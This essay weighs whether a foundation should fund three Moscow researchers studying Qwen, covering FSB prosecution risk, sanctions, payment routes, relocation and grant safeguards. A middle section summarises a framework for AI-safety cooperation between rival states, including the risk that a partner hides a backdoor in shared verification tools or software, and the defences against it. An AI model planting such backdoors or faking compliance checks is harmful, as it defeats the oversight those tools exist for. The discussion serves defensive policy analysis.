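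That conclusion may be too strong. Orlova relies heavily on counts of agreements, which are easy to sign, and also cites an estimate that Russia lost access to 97.5% of the world's subscription-based scientific output. Averages can also hide particularly important skills, so the grant's subject matters more than its size. A researcher who learned to run large models on small processors would be useful to a drone manufacturer, while one who learned to trace how Qwen stores facts probably would not. The grant might even keep three able people away from military work, at least while they are working on the project.

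The danger to researchers is a more serious objection. Orlova counts at least 40 scientists in detention, 14 of them on treason charges. Orlova also describes how the FSB now searches scientists' reports for poor work, obtains falsified expert assessments and brings charges of embezzling public money. One of the accused, Svetlana Mesyats, is a philosopher, so avoiding sensitive technology does not protect researchers from such charges. A foreign grant could increase the danger, because an investigator could claim that the state had paid for work a foreigner had already bought if the three researchers listed the same paper in their reports to the foundation and the ministry. No such case is publicly known, but a funder can reduce the risk by agreeing with the researchers on results separate from those the ministry funds.

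Refusing the grant would not make Moscow safe for the researchers, and a foundation that refuses every Russian applicant for their own protection takes a choice away from people who have few. But researchers can accept the danger only for themselves, and if the FSB questions a whole laboratory, a doctoral student who never saw the grant agreement may lose a contract. Keeping the project out of the laboratory reduces the risk to colleagues, though relatives remain exposed.

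Outside funding can also lend an institution respectability. Several dozen Russian university rectors published a letter supporting the war, and an institute run by one of them could use a Western foundation's name as proof that serious scientists still work with it. Some Western institutions cut ties partly to avoid giving this impression. The director of DESY, the German accelerator centre, told Physics Today (*In Ukraine, science will need rebuilding postwar*, 2022) that it had never before frozen scientific cooperation for political reasons but now wanted to send "a clear signal".

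Refusing to fund would be a weak signal, because few Russians would notice if a Californian foundation declined to pay three stipends. Isolation also does harm. Orlova writes that the world knows much less about what is happening inside Russia now that its sociologists, economists and historians have lost their joint projects. If the foundation pays individuals directly, the institute has little to display.

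### A framework for cooperation between rivals

Whether a joint project is too risky depends partly on its subject. Bucknall and colleagues examine this for technical AI safety research between countries that compete with each other. They consider four ways in which cooperation could go wrong:

- It could make the world's most capable AI systems more capable. Training a model on human preferences, for instance, makes it safer but also more useful.
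- It could help a rival catch up.
- It could reveal secrets about other technology. A joint estimate of how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure would require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.
- It could give a hostile partner an opportunity to hide a backdoor in shared software, or to misuse shared computers.

They then apply these risks to four research areas.

| Area | Example | Main concern | Suitability |
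|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Checking how much computing a training run used | Inspectors may learn about a data centre's security, or a partner may build in a way to fake compliance | Higher |
| Protocols and best practices | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments may bend standards to their own interests | Higher |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers or testing software | Misuse and tampering | Lower |
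| Evaluations | Testing what a model can do | Methods that bring out dangerous abilities, and access to the models themselves | Lower |

Verification is a relatively safe area for cooperation because the partners mostly confirm existing claims rather than discover new abilities. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. They suggest that partners develop verification tools openly and pay rewards for finding flaws, so that outsiders have a better chance of catching a hidden backdoor. Formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a system meets a specification, is riskier because it could reveal properties the system's developers did not know about.

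Protocols mostly record what all parties already know, so there is little to leak. Evaluations are riskier because a good test may require a method for getting the best performance out of a model. Researchers found, for example, that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the idea into their products. Bucknall and colleagues still consider tests for false or biased content much less sensitive than tests of hacking ability, and they think general testing infrastructure, such as Britain's Inspect software, probably reveals no secrets.

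Bucknall and colleagues' paper compares risks by argument, without measuring them, and does not assess the benefits of cooperation. Others have nonetheless used it to support broader claims. The *Singapore Consensus* cites it when calling research on managing AI's risks an "area of mutual interest", and says that agreeing on priorities and sharing results often "serves every party at little to no competitive cost". That is more optimistic than the paper, which finds possible risks in every area. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the consensus, including researchers at Chinese state-linked laboratories and one at the Emirati company G42, but it lists no Russian affiliations.

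Bucknall and colleagues write about governments, companies and academics, with the United States and China as their main example. Extending their framework to a private grant in Moscow changes some of the results. Governments can negotiate protocols fairly safely because each knows the other is bargaining, but a foundation that paid a state-linked institute to draft safety standards might mistake the Russian government's position for independent advice. Some evaluations become easier. For example, a test of how often open models give false medical answers in Russian involves no national secrets, and anyone can repeat it.

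Interpretability research on Qwen does not clearly belong to any of the four areas, but the four risks still apply. The findings would probably add little to the best models. They might help Russian companies that build on Qwen, though no more than they would help everyone else. Qwen's weights are public, so there is no secret to expose. A hostile partner could hide something in the project's code. The foundation could reduce that risk by having outsiders inspect the code and run it on an isolated computer.

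The framework therefore gives no strong reason to reject the Moscow project. The serious objections concern prosecution, diversion and the institute's control over the topic, which the framework leaves out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that states can cooperate without being naive about an adversary's intentions, and they emphasise verification. A foundation can verify a published experiment, but not what else the researchers work on.

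### Four ways to pay the Moscow team

The foundation could send its $200,000 through the institute, pay the three researchers as individuals, use a host in a third country, or pay for the team to move.

| | Control of the money | Main advantage | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the institute | The director | Access to larger computers | Sanctions, diversion and pressure on the topic |
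| To individuals | The researchers | The director cannot take a share | The researchers bear the legal risk in their own names |
| Third-country host | A university or charity outside Russia | An employer and bank outside Russia | Little protection if the team stays in Moscow |
| Relocation | The researchers and a new employer | Freedom to publish | Visas, cost and the risk of having to return |

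**Paying the institute** is the hardest option to defend, and often the hardest to do legally. The foundation would also have to keep checking who controls the institute. According to Reiter, Sberbank became one of Skoltech's proprietors in 2019, eight years after the school opened, so a check of the founding documents would have missed the bank. The best reason to pay an institute is that the project needs its computers, but that need also gives the director the most power over the research.

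Grants to individuals avoid much of this. Personal contacts have survived better than institutional ones, according to The Moscow Times' *Alienated From West, Russia's Scientists Grapple With Working in Isolation* (2024). One assistant professor told the newspaper that work with Finnish and Canadian scientists had continued with essentially no problems. But a stipend attracts more suspicion than a joint paper, and a researcher funded this way has no institution to share the blame.

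A grant agreement should let researchers keep what they have already received if sanctions or officials end the project. The researcher in *Let Russians go abroad* was at first asked to repay money. With that protection in the agreement, an individual grant could suit a short study of an open model if the work needs only one graphics card and no help from an employer.

A host in a third country can either forward money to researchers who stay at home or employ researchers who move there. If a charity in Armenia forwards money to a team in Moscow, the foundation pays an extra fee, the FSB can still find the payments, and American officials may suspect an attempt to get around sanctions. If the researchers live in Armenia and work for the host, they get many of the benefits of emigration without needing a Western visa. The Moscow Times (2024) describes Russian technology workers who live in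 Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Serbia and work remotely. Harvard's Scholars without Borders is a possible model, because its director told The Moscow Times (*In Search of Sanctuary*, 2023) that it helps uprooted academics wherever they have ended up.

The foundation should check the host as carefully as it would a Russian institute. According to Orlova, by May 2026 Russia had banned at least 18 Western universities, educational alliances and academic programmes as undesirable, including Tufts and George Washington University. A host can also have Russian partners. MIPT, which is under American sanctions, has been negotiating joint degrees in AI with MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi. MBZUAI could still be a host, but an American foundation would want to know whether anyone from MIPT would work on its project.

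### Moving researchers out of Russia

For most teams that are willing to leave, relocation is the best option, and some Russian researchers have asked for it. In *AI researchers from Russia looking for a new home*, an anonymous poster sought help for a group of specialists in fields such as language processing and computer vision, and thought that relocating as many people as possible would be good for AI safety.

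Funding researchers to emigrate needs more argument than the poster gave. A computer-vision specialist who moves from Moscow to an ordinary AI company in London does no safety work and may speed up the development of more powerful AI. The move would help if the specialist wanted to work on safety, or would otherwise have worked on Russian weapons. A safety funder should therefore support individuals with specific plans, and leave the funding of general emigration to others.

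The replies show how hard it was to help an unknown group. One person offered a remote junior programming job on software that finds Lego bricks, but could not sponsor a visa. Another pointed out that anonymity protected the coordinator but gave readers no reason to trust the coordinator, and that anonymous posters had often asked the site's moderators to vouch for them. A foundation could likewise ask a former colleague abroad to confirm who the researchers are and what they have done. It is unclear whether the group ever moved.

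Large groups can leave together if they have enough money. Bloomberg's *Ukraine War Brain Drain From Putin's Russia Is Far From Over* reports that after Yandex was divided, about 1,300 people were working abroad, in places such as Finland and Serbia, for a new company focused on AI. Three academics have much less bargaining power. A Russian commenting on *Drain Putin's brains*, a 2022 Effective Altruism Forum post, had waited two months for a British visa to attend a conference and never got it. Even paying a visa fee was difficult because Visa and Mastercard cards had stopped working in Russia.

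Existing charities help only some of the people who want to leave. CISRus (2025), writing about Russian scholars abroad, says support programmes mostly serve those who can prove political activity and persecution. An interpretability researcher who has never protested may not qualify, and a private foundation could help by dropping that requirement.

Leaving Russia does not guarantee a researcher a career abroad. Orlova describes fierce competition for academic jobs in the West and says that many scientists have returned. In 2024 The Moscow Times reported that many IT specialists had also returned because of money problems and an exemption from military service for technology workers, although more than half of those who left were still abroad. A short relocation grant could therefore do real harm, because a researcher who runs out of money in Belgrade after a year may go back to Moscow with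 no job and with bank records that show foreign funding.

Some exiles still think leaving was worthwhile. One scholar said in Times Higher Education's *Exiled Russian scholar* that a weak academic position with freedom was better than being a political prisoner. The British charity Cara helped a mathematical modeller reach Imperial College London, where he or she was glad to do science in safety but felt guilty towards opponents of the war who could not leave. People who move also lose much of the local influence that made them attractive to a funder. If they study open models, though, moving does very little harm to their research.

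### The chance of finishing

Projects in Russia can end with almost no warning. Germany froze its science partnerships with Russia within a day of the 2022 invasion, according to the American Institute of Physics. Orlova writes that 86 multilateral projects involving Russia were then under way in the EU's main research programmes.

Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that sanctions, a ban or an official's decision forces the team to stop. Nobody knows the real rate, and this one is invented to show the method. A two-year project has to survive 24 such months:

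Chance of finishing = 0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.48

Average months of work = 1 + 0.97 + 0.97² + … + 0.97²³ = (1 − 0.97²⁴) ÷ 0.03 ≈ 17.3

The second line counts the termination month as a month of work. If the team loses that month too, the average is 16.8, so it is about 17 months either way.

About 48% of projects would run for the full two years, and the rest would stop after 11 months on average. If an unfinished study is worthless, the foundation gets only 48% of the value it hoped for, even though the average project runs for 17.3 of the 24 months, or 72%. The foundation could raise this to 65% by funding four consecutive six-month studies, each with its own paper, because about 2.6 of the four would be finished on average.

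| Monthly chance of termination | Chance of finishing two years | Average months of work | Six-month studies finished, out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | 21.4 | 3.4 |
| 3% | 48% | 17.3 | 2.6 |
| 5% | 29% | 14.2 | 2.0 |

Early termination also reduces the cost advantage of funding work in Moscow. With a 3% chance of termination each month, the expected work falls from six person-years to 4.3, still about twice what the same money buys in the West. But if the money goes through the institute, and the institute withdraws $80,000 of its own support as in the earlier diversion example, only about 2.4 of those 4.3 person-years are additional.

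Relocation looks competitive even though it costs more. Suppose each researcher costs $45,000 a year in Belgrade and moving costs $20,000 in total. The $200,000 then pays for two people for two years, with nothing left for computers. If the chance of termination there is 1% a month, the foundation can expect 3.1 person-years from completed two-year projects, compared with 2.9 in Moscow. These figures are invented too, and the difference is too small to matter, but the comparison leaves out the danger of prosecution, which is much greater in Moscow.

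The calculation also assumes that projects fail independently, but a new war or law could stop every Moscow grant in the same week. Ten small grants would therefore not be much safer than one large one.

### Safeguards and their limits

Open publication lets outsiders check the work. The foundation can publish the research question before the project begins, and the team can later release its results, data and code. If a study of deception has turned into a study of refusals, readers will notice, but they will not learn why it changed or see results that the team never wrote down.

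A strict duty to publish could also put the researchers in danger. If the FSB objected to a paper, they would have to choose between breaking the agreement and defying the FSB. The agreement should therefore let them withhold a result without losing their pay. But this also makes it easier for a director to suppress results, and no wording can fully solve that problem.

**Staged payment** limits how much the foundation can lose. After buying the processors for $40,000, it could pay the other $160,000 in eight quarterly instalments of $20,000. A sudden ban would leave at most one instalment and the processors in Moscow. But every transfer needs another sanctions check and gives a bank another chance to refuse it. The researchers, who may have turned down other work for a two-year project, would have only three months of secure income at a time. They would also have a reason to report good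 progress even if they had made none.

Both sides should have the right to stop the grant. The foundation could use it if the institute came under sanctions, changed the topic or demanded the data. The researchers should be able to stop without giving a reason, since the real one might be unsafe to put in writing. Stopping would be easier for them if the foundation set aside three months of stipends outside Russia, about $17,500 for the team, though new sanctions might make it illegal to pay them. Stopping the grant also would not take back knowledge already shared.

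Informed consent requires more than a warning in the grant agreement. The foundation should pay for independent advice from a Russian lawyer the researchers choose, and tell them about its other grants and donors. It should discuss the risks with them again whenever the law or the lists change. Even so, the lawyer cannot say how likely prosecution is. A signed form that mentions treason could also look incriminating if the FSB searched the researcher's flat.

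A foundation will also find it hard to know whether a researcher with little other income has agreed freely. One test is to offer the researcher an equally well-funded place abroad, with help for family members who want to come. Researchers who still choose Moscow may have good reasons, such as elderly parents or students they do not want to abandon. If the researcher would rather leave, the foundation should spend the money on the move.
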